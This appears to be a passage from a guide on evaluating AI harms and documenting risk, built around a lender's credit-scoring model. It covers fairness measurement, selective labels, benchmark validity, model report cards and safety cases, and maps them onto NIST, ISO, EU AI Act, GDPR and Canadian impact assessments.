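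The lender should also check refusals that nobody challenged. Suppose that 600 of the 12,000 refused applicants object in a year, and the lender reverses 60 refusals because of errors. It also draws 300 of the 11,400 unchallenged refusals at random, compares them with bank and employment records, and finds five errors that would have changed the result. That rate of 1.7% implies about 190 wrong refusals among the unchallenged cases. The lender therefore corrected 60 of roughly 250 wrong refusals, about a quarter, through objections. With only five errors in the sample, the true number among unchallenged refusals could plausibly be from 80 to 440, so the lender should combine each year's sample with earlier ones.

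To see where people drop out, the lender can also track how many letters come back undelivered, how many people start an objection but don't finish it, and how objection rates differ by language and age. If 6% of people object after receiving an English letter but only 1% do after receiving a Spanish one, the lender should test the Spanish letter before concluding that its Spanish-speaking applicants are satisfied.

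The share of refusals that reviewers overturn needs similar care, because it falls if the first decisions improve but also if reviewers stop reading the files. The lender can tell these apart by planting errors in some files and checking whether reviewers catch them. It should also record how many people received a loan offer after their refusals were reversed, and how long that took. It should send offers to the five applicants in the sample as well, even though they never wrote to the lender.

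## Writing an evaluation report tied to specific harms

Those five applicants were refused a loan because of errors in their files. Other people have an accurate file and are still refused because the model underrates them. They would have repaid, but they can't prove that with a card statement, and the lender's reviewers reverse a refusal only when a recorded value is wrong or misleading. Only the harm-linked evaluation report, which covers many people at once, can reveal such mistakes.

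### What each row contains

Each row of the report covers one harm and has eight entries.

| Entry | What to write | Too vague to check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | What happens to a person, in words that person would recognise | "Bias" |
| People exposed | Which people, and how many a year | "Customers" |
| Pathway | Each step from the model's output to the harm | "Inaccurate outputs" |
| Measurement | What the evaluators counted, on which data and which version of the model | "Fairness score" |
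| Limit | The worst acceptable result, the reason for it, and who approved it when | "An acceptable level" |
| Result | The figure for each group, with its uncertainty | "Passed" |
| Residual risk | How many people the harm still reaches after the safeguards | "Low" |
| Decision | What the organisation will do, who decided, and the deadline | "Continue to monitor" |

The lender should complete the first five entries before anyone sees a result, as with the tests of its explanations. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, likewise tell developers to set risk limits and consider them when deciding whether to go ahead.

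Writing out the pathway to harm shows where a safeguard could work. The lender's model returns a low score, the underwriter accepts it, the lender sends a refusal letter, and the applicant borrows at a higher price elsewhere or goes without. Giving underwriters more evidence could prevent the refusal, while a better letter can only help the applicant reverse it.

### Choosing the harms

A published taxonomy helps the lender avoid overlooking harms. Barrett and colleagues, for example, list effects on individuals' health, safety, well-being and rights, on vulnerable groups, and on society. But nobody can count a heading such as "bias and discrimination", so before filling in a row the lender has to work out who would suffer, at which step, and what they would lose.

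Incident records are more concrete. In Michigan, people didn't see accusations of fraud sent to online accounts they had stopped using. Similarly, an applicant to the lender could never see the refusal letter and miss the chance to object. The Earnest settlement suggests another possible harm, which is that the letter gives the wrong reason. The lender's own log of objections is also a source of incidents. All these records are more likely to include harms that somebody noticed and could prove.

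Consultation can reveal the other harms. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that evaluators have few shared ways of letting experts and affected communities shape what they measure, and that skilled benchmark developers may lack the experience to identify what matters. Suppose the lender spends an afternoon with debt advisers and learns from them, as it could not from its own files, that refused clients often apply to four more lenders the same week and that each application leaves a mark on their credit record.

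The lender can't test for every harm on the resulting list. It should rank the harms by how many people they affect, how severe they are, and whether those people can undo the damage, and record which harms it left out and why. An irreversible harm may deserve a test before a minor one, even if it is rarer.

### Does the test measure the harm?

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence for the claims people base on it. Construct validity is often in doubt. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

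Bean and colleagues distinguish several kinds of validity, which the lender can turn into questions about its own test:

- Content validity: does the test cover every important part of the harm, including applicants with short credit histories?
- Predictive validity: do the results match what later happens to real applicants?
- Convergent validity: does another test of the same harm give a similar answer?
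- Discriminant validity: does the result differ from those of tests for other things, such as general accuracy?

Repeating the test doesn't answer these questions. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to cover.

The harm in this row is that the lender refuses people who would have repaid, so the evaluators should count refusals among creditworthy people in each of the two groups and compare them. This is a version of equal opportunity, a standard Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016. Comparing approval rates would be the easiest fairness test, because it needs no repayment data, but it doesn't measure this harm. A difference in approval rates may reflect a real difference in debts, and one group can have many mistaken refusals even when the rates are equal.

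Even this standard can measure a different harm. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) also applies equal opportunity to credit, but it tests whether a model is equally good in each group at identifying people who default. Missing them mainly costs the lender money. An evaluator who copied that test would learn nothing about creditworthy people who were turned away, despite using a respected fairness measure.

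When language models are evaluated, the method of scoring answers can matter more than the questions. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put the questions from five safety benchmarks to 13 open models and scored the answers with all five benchmarks' methods. One benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the answers to its questions unsafe, while the other four rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the scorer generally affected the results more than changing the questions did, although they call this suggestive because the sample was small. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but a model adapted for finance moved nine places out of 13, which should worry a lender that chooses such a model by its safety ranking.

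### The gap between two groups

The lender takes 4,500 people who repaid loans it granted before it bought the current model, and submits their original applications to that model. It would have refused 400 of the 4,000 people in group A, or 10%, and 75 of the 500 in group B, or 15%. The gap is 5 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample, is

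√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 4,000 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.0167

or about 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of 5, which gives 1.7 to 8.3 points.

The overall refusal rate of 10.6% hides the gap, because group B makes up only a ninth of the sample. If the model refused 30% of group B, the overall rate would still be only 12.2%.

The lender had set a limit of 3 points, which lies inside the interval, so the test proves neither compliance nor a breach. The lender should have decided in advance how to treat an unclear result. If an unclear result counts as a pass, a lender can pass by testing very few people. A better rule would require the whole interval to lie below the limit.

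That rule is fair only with enough data. A model with no gap would fail more than 40% of the time with 500 people from group B, but only about 5% of the time with 2,000. If the lender's model still refused 15% of those 2,000, the interval would run from about 3.2 to 6.8 points, which would show a breach. The lender should therefore set the sample size when it sets the limit.

The limit also needs a reason that a manager can understand before signing it. About 2,000 creditworthy people from group B apply each year, so a limit of 3 points allows up to 60 more mistaken refusals among them than they would face at group A's rate. A lender could also meet a limit on the gap alone by refusing more people in group A. If the model refused 13% of creditworthy people in group A instead of 10%, the gap would shrink to 2 points without helping anyone in group B. So the lender should also limit the rate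 of mistaken refusals in each group, say to 12%.

Evaluators may also have difficulty knowing who belongs to which group. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for a personal loan about their race, so evaluators often estimate it from names and addresses. Random errors in these labels make a model look fairer than it is. If one in five people labelled as group B actually belonged to group A, the measured refusal rate for group B would fall from 15% to 14%, and the gap between the groups would fall to about 4 points.

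### How many people the safeguards miss

At 15%, the model wrongly refuses about 300 of the 2,000 creditworthy people in group B each year. If 20% of them (60 people) seek a review and 60% of those (36 people) succeed, 264 remain wrongly refused. Because the 15% is uncertain, that number could be from about 210 to 320.

Both assumptions are optimistic. Only 5% of the lender's refused applicants object. At that rate, 15 of the 300 would ask for a review and nine would succeed, so 291 would stay refused. The 60% success rate is also doubtful, because an appeals procedure can't do much when the model misjudges applicants whose files are accurate.

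The lender therefore has to change how it uses the model. If the groups are defined by race or sex, it can't lower the pass mark for group B, because US credit law forbids that kind of unequal treatment. It can let underwriters consider evidence the model doesn't use, such as on-time rent payments, for everyone who scores between 480 and 499. It can also ask the provider for a model that separates good borrowers from bad ones as well as the current one does, but with a smaller gap.

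### The repayments nobody sees

The 4,500 people in the test all got a loan under the lender's old rules. The lender never found out whether the people those rules refused would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this the selective labels problem, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Including the missing people could change the result a lot. Suppose the old rules also refused 200 creditworthy people in group A and 100 in group B, and the new model would refuse 60% of each. The new model's refusal rate would then be 520 out of 4,200 in group A (12.4%) and 135 out of 600 in group B (22.5%), a gap of about 10 percentage points instead of 5. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the general point that a gap calculated from accepted people leaves out any gap among those rejected.

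A few lenders have paid to learn how the applicants they normally reject would repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the normal way. In a simulation, a test on accepted borrowers predicted that about 1% of the loans a model approved would go bad, when the true figure was about 21%.

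Kozodoi and colleagues also propose a cheaper correction. They randomly label each refused applicant as repaying or defaulting, using the probability of default from an earlier score, then calculate the model's performance and repeat until the average settles. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in estimating how well a model ranks borrowers from 0.123 to 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method is good for forecasting losses but risky for testing for this harm. If the earlier score underrated group B, many of its creditworthy members will be labelled as defaulters, which will make their refusals look justified.

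*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) calculates a range for the repayment rate among refused people instead of filling in their missing outcomes. The evaluator states how far the odds of repayment may differ between accepted and refused people with the same file. Suppose 80% of accepted people with a certain file repaid, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the odds for refused people could be anywhere from half to twice that, between 67% and 89% of them would have repaid. Data on more accepted borrowers would make the 80% more precise but would not narrow that range. Only outcomes for refused people or a stronger assumption can narrow it.

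The lender doesn't need all of those outcomes. Mansouri's experiments hid known loan repayments and then recovered about 16% of the hidden outcomes. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large errors when the method chose the most informative cases, but only 16% when it chose cases at random. A credit bureau may show the lender whether refused applicants repaid a similar loan elsewhere. The lender could also approve a small random sample of people it would normally refuse. Some of them will default and be worse off for it, so these loans should be small and the lender should not pursue the borrowers aggressively.

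With these reservations, the lender can complete the row:

| Entry | The lender's row |
|---|---|
| Harm | A person who would have repaid is refused a loan |
| People exposed | About 2,000 creditworthy applicants a year in group B |
| Pathway | Low score; underwriter accepts it; refusal; costlier credit or none |
| Measurement | Refusals among 4,500 past borrowers who repaid, by group; people whom the old rules refused are missing |
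| Limit | Gap of 3 points, with the whole interval below it; 12% in each group |
| Result | 10% and 15%; gap of 5 points, interval 1.7 to 8.3; compliance not shown |
| Residual risk | About 264 people a year after reviews, and more if few ask for one |
| Decision | Extra evidence for scores of 480 to 499 from next month; retest with 2,000 people from group B within six months; stop using the model for refusals if the whole interval is then above 3 |

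The head of lending signs the decision, and the 264 people go into the lender's risk register as a residual risk with an owner.

### Reports on general-purpose models

A large language model has thousands of possible uses, so its developer reports results on general benchmarks. The lender then has to judge whether those results are relevant to its own use, such as drafting refusal letters.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and presents a short summary card meant to make such results easier to find and check. The card lists the languages and types of input that the developer tested. For each ability or safety feature, it gives the benchmark, the scoring method, how the developer prompted the model, and the result. It also has a section for risk assessments by outsiders. A procedure for challenging a claim should accompany the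 card.

Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in cards for three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets. A model that scored 90 on five datasets and 33.6 on the sixth would have the same average. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also warns that safety decisions often depend on a specific component, so one overall score can't settle them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Dhar and colleagues found no specific safety tests. Google's announcement of Gemini Flash 2.0 described a safety committee's review but gave no concrete findings. Blank fields on a card make these gaps visible, though Dhar and colleagues say they haven't yet tested whether the format is useful to readers. The cards proposed in *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also record who did the testing and what access they had.

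*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding standard, with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The criteria cover the threat, how the test was built, how the testers got the best performance out of the model, the results, a comparison with people, and the interpretation. Under two of them, which closely match the lender's limit and decision entries, the developer should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and print that body's statement.

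McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could extend STREAM to other subjects fairly easily. But like any completeness score, STREAM measures how fully a test is reported, not how good the test is.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing fully how the testers prompted the model, and stating what would prove the conclusions wrong.

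The version of a test used in an evaluation can change what the results suggest about risk. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1, which suggests no increase in risk. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators used their harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

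Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard, although they invited the companies to object. The reports are also old now. Newer system cards can be very long but may still lack the seven missing items. A buyer can check any new card for them in about an hour.

### Why averages mislead

An average can also hide how often a model fails on a task it usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times. The paper calculates both the usual score, which is the chance that a single answer is right, and the chance that a model answers all four variants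 in a family correctly four times each, which is 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. Small differences on the first grew into large ones on the second:

| Model | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

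If errors were spread at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models do much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer would help with the second kind but not the first.

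Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but they weren't asked to answer each one 16 times.

The lesson applies to the lender if it uses a model to read scanned documents, since 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Suppose the model reads each of the three figures in an application correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right in 94% of applications, and about 2,350 of the 40,000 applications a year contain a mistake. If the errors cluster on one type of document, such as handwritten payslips, fewer applications contain a mistake, but the same people get a wrong figure every time they apply. The evaluation report should therefore give the error rate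 per application and for the worst type of document, as well as the average.

### From test results to a safety case

A test result supports a claim only if several assumptions hold. A safety case sets these out in a structured argument that states the main claim, the conditions that must hold for it to be true, and the evidence for each condition. Engineers have long used safety cases for systems such as railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims and arguments used in AI safety cases. A claim can assert safety outright or only under stated constraints. The arguments include comparisons with another system, formal risk analysis, and structured expert judgement where test evidence is incomplete.

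The lender should make a constrained claim: "For personal loans, version 4 of the model refuses creditworthy people in group B at most 3 percentage points more often than those in group A."

| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The people tested resemble all creditworthy applicants | Random small loans; credit bureau records | Weak: everyone tested had passed the old rules |
| The group labels are accurate | Comparison with volunteers who state their group | Not yet checked |
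| The whole interval lies below 3 points | Test on 4,500 borrowers | Fails: it reaches 8.3 |
| The lender uses the version it tested | Provider's version log | Holds |

The claim needs all four conditions, so the lender can't make it. A larger sample might satisfy the third condition, but that would not be enough, because even an interval from 0 to 2 points would give little information about the people missing from the data.

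An organisation usually writes its own safety case, and a good writer can make a weak argument look complete. The lender should therefore ask somebody who gains nothing from the model's release to challenge each condition, and keep the objections and replies in the file.

### Harms that resist measurement

Some critics would say that the format favours harms that are easy to count, and there is evidence for this. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks ranked models on the same type of harm, the average correlation was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy and 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence. A limit on a "privacy score" would mean little if another benchmark ranked the models differently. One reason, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), is that whether a remark is hateful depends on who says it to whom, and a test that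 strips out the context can't capture that.

Other harms build up slowly. ImpactBench notes that several widely reported cases of harm from AI developed over many interactions rather than in any single response. A lender's chatbot that encouraged a borrower to take on slightly more debt each month could pass a test of every reply taken alone. Still other harms leave no record. If people in group B hear that the lender refuses people like them and stop applying, the refusal rate may even fall.

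The report can still include such harms. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to document and track important risks that they can't yet measure. For each of these harms, the lender would write "not measured" in the report, explain why, and replace the numerical limit with an event that forces a decision. For people who have stopped applying, the lender could interview 20 clients of local debt advisers each year. If three or more said they no longer bother to apply, the head of lending would have to review the lender's letters and advertising.

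The critics are still right that managers will look at the numbers first. A row that reports an interval and a limit is harder to ignore than one that reports three interviews, so the lender should require a signed decision for both kinds of row. Some decisions need no measurement. If the provider offered to infer applicants' health from their card purchases, for example, the lender could decline without first estimating how many people the practice would hurt.

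## Connecting the documents to risk management and impact assessments

The head of lending signs the row about wrongly refused applicants once, but several other processes need the same facts. The lender's risk team needs them for the risk register, which lists each identified risk with its owner, treatment and current status. EU law requires the lender to carry out two impact assessments, which are structured studies of a system's likely effects on people. The provider must keep its own risk file. If each team collects its own figures, the lender may tell a regulator that the model wrongly refuses 300 people a year in group B and tell its board that the number is 264. Both figures are correct, since 300 is the number before reviews and 264 is the number after them, but someone reading only one document would not know that.

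The lender should therefore record each fact once, such as the number of people exposed, the test used or its result, and refer to that record in every process. Each process still needs its own conclusion because each applies a different standard to the facts.

### What the risk frameworks require

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk it will tolerate, since NIST sets no level. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, whom it affects and how it could hurt them. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers deciding what to do about each risk and documenting what remains. One outcome under Measure is that people can report problems and appeal results, and the organisation uses this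 feedback in its evaluations. The lender already does this when it sends its log of objections to the evaluators.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its use of AI. It requires the organisation to assess and treat risks, assess effects on individuals and society, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to give more detailed guidance on AI risk, but organisations cannot be certified against it.

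Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Providers must reduce these risks and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. They must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, much like the limit in the lender's evaluation report. The lender has no duties under Article 9, but it has data on real applicants that the provider needs.

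The European standard EN 18286 describes the quality management system that Article 17 requires of the same providers. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, announced the standard's publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), describing it as the first standard in support of the Act. It gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

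The October 2025 draft of the standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), lists complaints and reports of investigations into them among the inputs to the provider's management review. Its definition of a complaint includes any statement that a system has caused harm. But refused applicants complain to the lender, and most will never learn the provider's name. The lender's contract with the provider should therefore specify how often the lender passes on its log of objections, with names removed.

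### Which European standards are still drafts

A harmonised standard is a European standard that, once cited in the Official Journal, gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance. In *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), the European Parliament's research service counted only one, EN 18286, for the AI Act on 21 October. The Commission had requested the standards on high-risk systems in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

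A July list from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), shows the main drafts:

- risk management (prEN 18228);
- logging, transparency and human oversight (the three parts of prEN 18229);
- cybersecurity (prEN 18282);
- bias (prEN 18283);
- the quality and governance of datasets (prEN 18284);
- conformity assessment, meaning checks that a system meets the rules (prEN 18285).

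The same list includes a planned technical report on assessing effects on fundamental rights.

The risk-management draft matters most for the harm-linked evaluation report. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has separate clauses on criteria for acceptable risk, test plans, test reports, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels. Two providers could therefore both follow the standard even if one allowed a gap of 3 points between two groups and the other allowed a gap of 10. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft, shows that public comments there closed on 11 November.

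CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it gets a positive result in the comment round. The drafting committee then deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication. A provider could therefore have to update its risk file soon after finishing it.

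### What a presumption of compliance covers

If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can still show that it doesn't. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex maps the Act's requirements to clauses of each cited standard. A buyer can use it to check which requirements a standard covers.

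In the 2025 draft of EN 18286, that annex covers most of Article 17, the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation, and the monitoring of systems after sale. It doesn't cover accuracy, data quality or human oversight. It covers the duty to have a risk management system only if that system complies with Article 9, for which no harmonised standard yet exists. According to the annex, the presumption of conformity lasts only while the Official Journal lists the standard, and other EU laws may also apply.

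The presumption applies to the provider and does not show that the lender sends accurate letters, staffs its reviews or treats applicants lawfully. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives the provider no presumption. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith explains that the EU left ISO/IEC 42001 out because the Commission's AI Office did not consider it fully aligned with the Act. The standard may still save work. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a sales page from the British standards body BSI, says that companies with an existing ISO/IEC 42001 system can use a mapping to the Act's obligations.

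### The two assessments the lender must carry out

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The lender therefore has to complete one before it first uses a high-risk scoring system, once the duty starts to apply in December 2027. The town that ranks housing applications would need one too if its software counts as high-risk. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 27*, the assessment has six elements, which the lender could complete as follows:

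1. The processes that use the system: scoring applications for personal loans, with underwriters who can override the score.
2. The period and frequency of use: 40,000 applications a year until the contract ends.
3. The people and groups likely to be affected: all applicants, with separate entries for group B and for people with short credit histories.
4. The specific risks of harm to them: wrongful refusal, false records and misleading reasons, taking into account the provider's instructions for use.
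5. The arrangements for human oversight: the overseer's entry in the explanation specification.
6. The measures to take if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints: the recourse playbook.

The lender must send the results to the authority that supervises the system. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Using the provider's assessment is convenient for describing the model but risky for the third and fourth elements, because the provider doesn't know who applies to this lender.

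The notification must include a completed questionnaire on a template that the AI Office has to develop, possibly with an automated tool. In July 2026, *AI Impact Assessment Template*, from the software vendor Aona, described the official template as still in development, and there is no public sign that the AI Office has issued it since. The lender can draft its answers under the six headings now and move them into the official form later.

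Article 35 of the GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. This includes extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. In the assessment, the lender must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the lender must consult the data protection authority before processing starts.

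The question of necessity has no direct equivalent in Article 27. In answering it, the lender might ask why it stores an applicant's whole employment history when the model uses only the months in the current job. The other three parts overlap with Article 27 so much that the Act lets a deployer refer to the data protection assessment or copy from it.

### ISO/IEC 42005 and Canada's four levels

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives voluntary guidance on when to assess an AI system's effects on people and society, what to document, and how to fit the assessment into an organisation's other processes. A lender that already does the two EU assessments would use it mainly as a checklist for anything those assessments leave out, such as benefits and effects on society.

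Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which federal departments must complete for automated decision systems that fall under a government directive, is a scored questionnaire. Some questions add points for risk, such as how long the effects of a decision last and how easily someone can reverse them. Others award points for safeguards. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine the level:

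| Level | Score | Typical effects |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or no impact; brief and reversible |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible |

The level determines the department's duties, including independent review, notice, explanation and human involvement. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

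If a department earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with a score of 54% would then drop to about 46%, from level III to level II, and could make decisions without human involvement. This is a strong incentive to adopt safeguards, but many of the safeguard questions are about whether a procedure exists, and few are about whether it works. Michigan's fraud system had an appeals procedure that failed many people. A department that claims points for its appeals procedure should attach data on how many people used it and what happened to them.

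The Canadian assessment doesn't bind a private lender, but its questions about duration and reversibility would improve most risk registers.

### From document fields to processes

The table shows where the lender or its provider can use each field. An entry means the field supplies evidence for the process but doesn't complete it.

| Field | NIST framework | ISO/IEC standards | Provider: Article 9 and EN 18286 | Lender: Article 27 and GDPR Article 35 | Canada |
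|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation specification: role and purpose | Map: users and affected people | Interested parties | Instructions for use | Processes and people affected | Description of the project |
| Explanation specification: content, form, timing | Measure: explanation of outputs | Information for interested parties | Information for deployers | Safeguards for people's rights | Notice and explanation |
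| Explanation specification: overseer's entry | Map: human oversight | Roles and competence | Design and training for oversight | Oversight arrangements | Human involvement |
| Playbook: routes, owners, deadlines | Manage: appeal and override | Reporting of concerns | Handling of complaints | Complaint arrangements | Recourse |
| Playbook: log of objections | Measure: feedback | Management review | Monitoring after sale; management review | Evidence for updating both | Evidence for the next review |
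| Playbook: remedy and search for others | Manage: response and recovery | Corrective action | Corrective action | Measures if harm occurs | Recourse |
| Evaluation report: harm, people, pathway | Map: likely impacts | Impact assessment | Identification of risks | Specific risks to people | Impact questions |
| Evaluation report: limit | Govern: risk tolerance | Risk criteria | Criteria for acceptable risk | Support for the judgement of risk | None: the level sets duties |
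| Evaluation report: measurement and result | Measure: test results | Verification and validation | Test report | Support for the judgement of risk | Evidence of testing |
| Evaluation report: residual risk | Manage: documented residual risk | Acceptance of residual risk | Residual and overall risk | Whether to consult the data authority | No separate entry |
| Evaluation report: decision | Manage: whether to proceed | Treatment plan | Risk controls | Measures if harm occurs | Approval according to level |

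The table omits two of the specification's fields, the explanation's fidelity and its acceptance test. Both support several rows, but none of these processes has an obvious place for them. The lender should attach them anyway, because otherwise an authority that reads "applicants receive an explanation" will have no evidence that the explanation is accurate.

### Following one harm through the processes

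Refusing loans to people who would have repaid them is a harm that belongs in nearly every column. Suppose the lender gives this harm the identifier H-07 and uses it everywhere.

1. In the impact assessment, the lender lists the harm and the 2,000 or so creditworthy people in group B who apply each year. It hasn't tested the model yet, so it writes "rate unknown" and the date of the test.
2. The risk register gets an entry with the head of lending as owner, a limit of 3 points on the gap, and the status "untested".
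3. After the first test, the status becomes "compliance not shown", and the lender enters the 264 people still wrongly refused after reviews as the residual risk.
4. Underwriters start to consider rent payments for scores from 480 to 499. The lender therefore changes the refusal letter, because applicants in that range have to know that they can send proof of rent.
5. After six months, the log shows that only 5% of refused applicants in group B object, not the 20% that the lender assumed, so the residual risk rises to 291 people. The lender leaves the rent evidence out of this figure until it has measured the effect.
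6. The retest with more people from group B puts the whole interval above the limit, so the lender stops using the model for refusals, as the signed decision requires. It changes the register, updates the impact assessment and sends the result to the provider.

Separate documents usually fail at the fifth step. The people who estimate residual risk are seldom the ones who answer objections, so an assumption of 20% can go uncorrected for years even though a log contradicts it. The shared identifier makes comparing the two a routine task.

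Article 27 requires the lender to update an outdated assessment, but is unclear about whether the lender must notify the authority again. Sending the new version takes little effort, and without it the authority would hold an assessment that the lender knows is wrong.

### Where the mappings break

A company's risk register usually measures risk to the company. Wrongly refusing 291 people costs the lender about $73,000 a year, assuming a profit of $250 per loan. If the lender classes any loss below $1 million as low, H-07 will rank near the bottom of its register. Risk to the company can also fall while risk to applicants rises. For example, if fewer people appeal, the lender spends less on reviews and more people stay wrongly refused.

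The frameworks differ on whose risk they cover. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice often means the organisation's own objectives. NIST lists harms to people, organisations and ecosystems. The European draft on risk management covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The register therefore needs one column for harm to people and another for cost to the lender, and the lender should never add or average the two.

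Rating scales cause a similar problem because the three regimes treat safeguards differently. Under the AI Act, credit scoring stays high-risk however good the safeguards are. Canada's impact level can fall when a department adds safeguards. Under the GDPR, the lender must consult the authority if a high risk remains after safeguards. A shared database with a single "high, medium or low" risk field would mix up all three ratings. The lender should store the facts behind the ratings, such as the number of people affected, the severity of the harm and whether those people can reverse it, and work out each rating separately.

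Matching clauses between standards does not establish compliance. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 includes a table of correspondence with ISO/IEC 42001, but it matches whole chapters, such as "Support" with "Support". A consultant could use it to mark chapters as compliant without checking any records. The table also lists no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the clause on a strategy for regulatory compliance, which regulators are likely to care about most.

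A mapping is still useful for finding evidence and gaps. To keep it accurate, the lender can require every cell to name a record, its version and the person who checked that the record meets the requirement. For example, a cell would need to say "evaluation report 2, row H-07, checked by the compliance officer in March" rather than just "See evaluation report".

### When to update

Under Article 27, the deployer decides whether an element of its assessment has changed. The GDPR requires a review at least when the risk changes, and Canada requires an update when a system's functions or scope change. A busy manager can easily conclude that nothing has changed, so the lender should write down in advance which changes trigger a review.

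| Event | What the lender reopens |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a new model version | Every test result for the old version; the reference applicant; live advice to refused applicants |
| The pass mark changes | Letters and advice; the number of people exposed to each harm |
| The lender adds a product or a new group of applicants | Both impact assessments and the list of harms |
| A confirmed error affects ten or more people | The risk register, the search for others and the specific risks |
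| A test misses a limit, or data contradict an assumption | Residual risk and the signed decision |
| A law or standard changes | The mapping first, then any field that no longer meets the requirement |
| A year passes without any of these | The triggers themselves, starting with whether anyone was watching for them |

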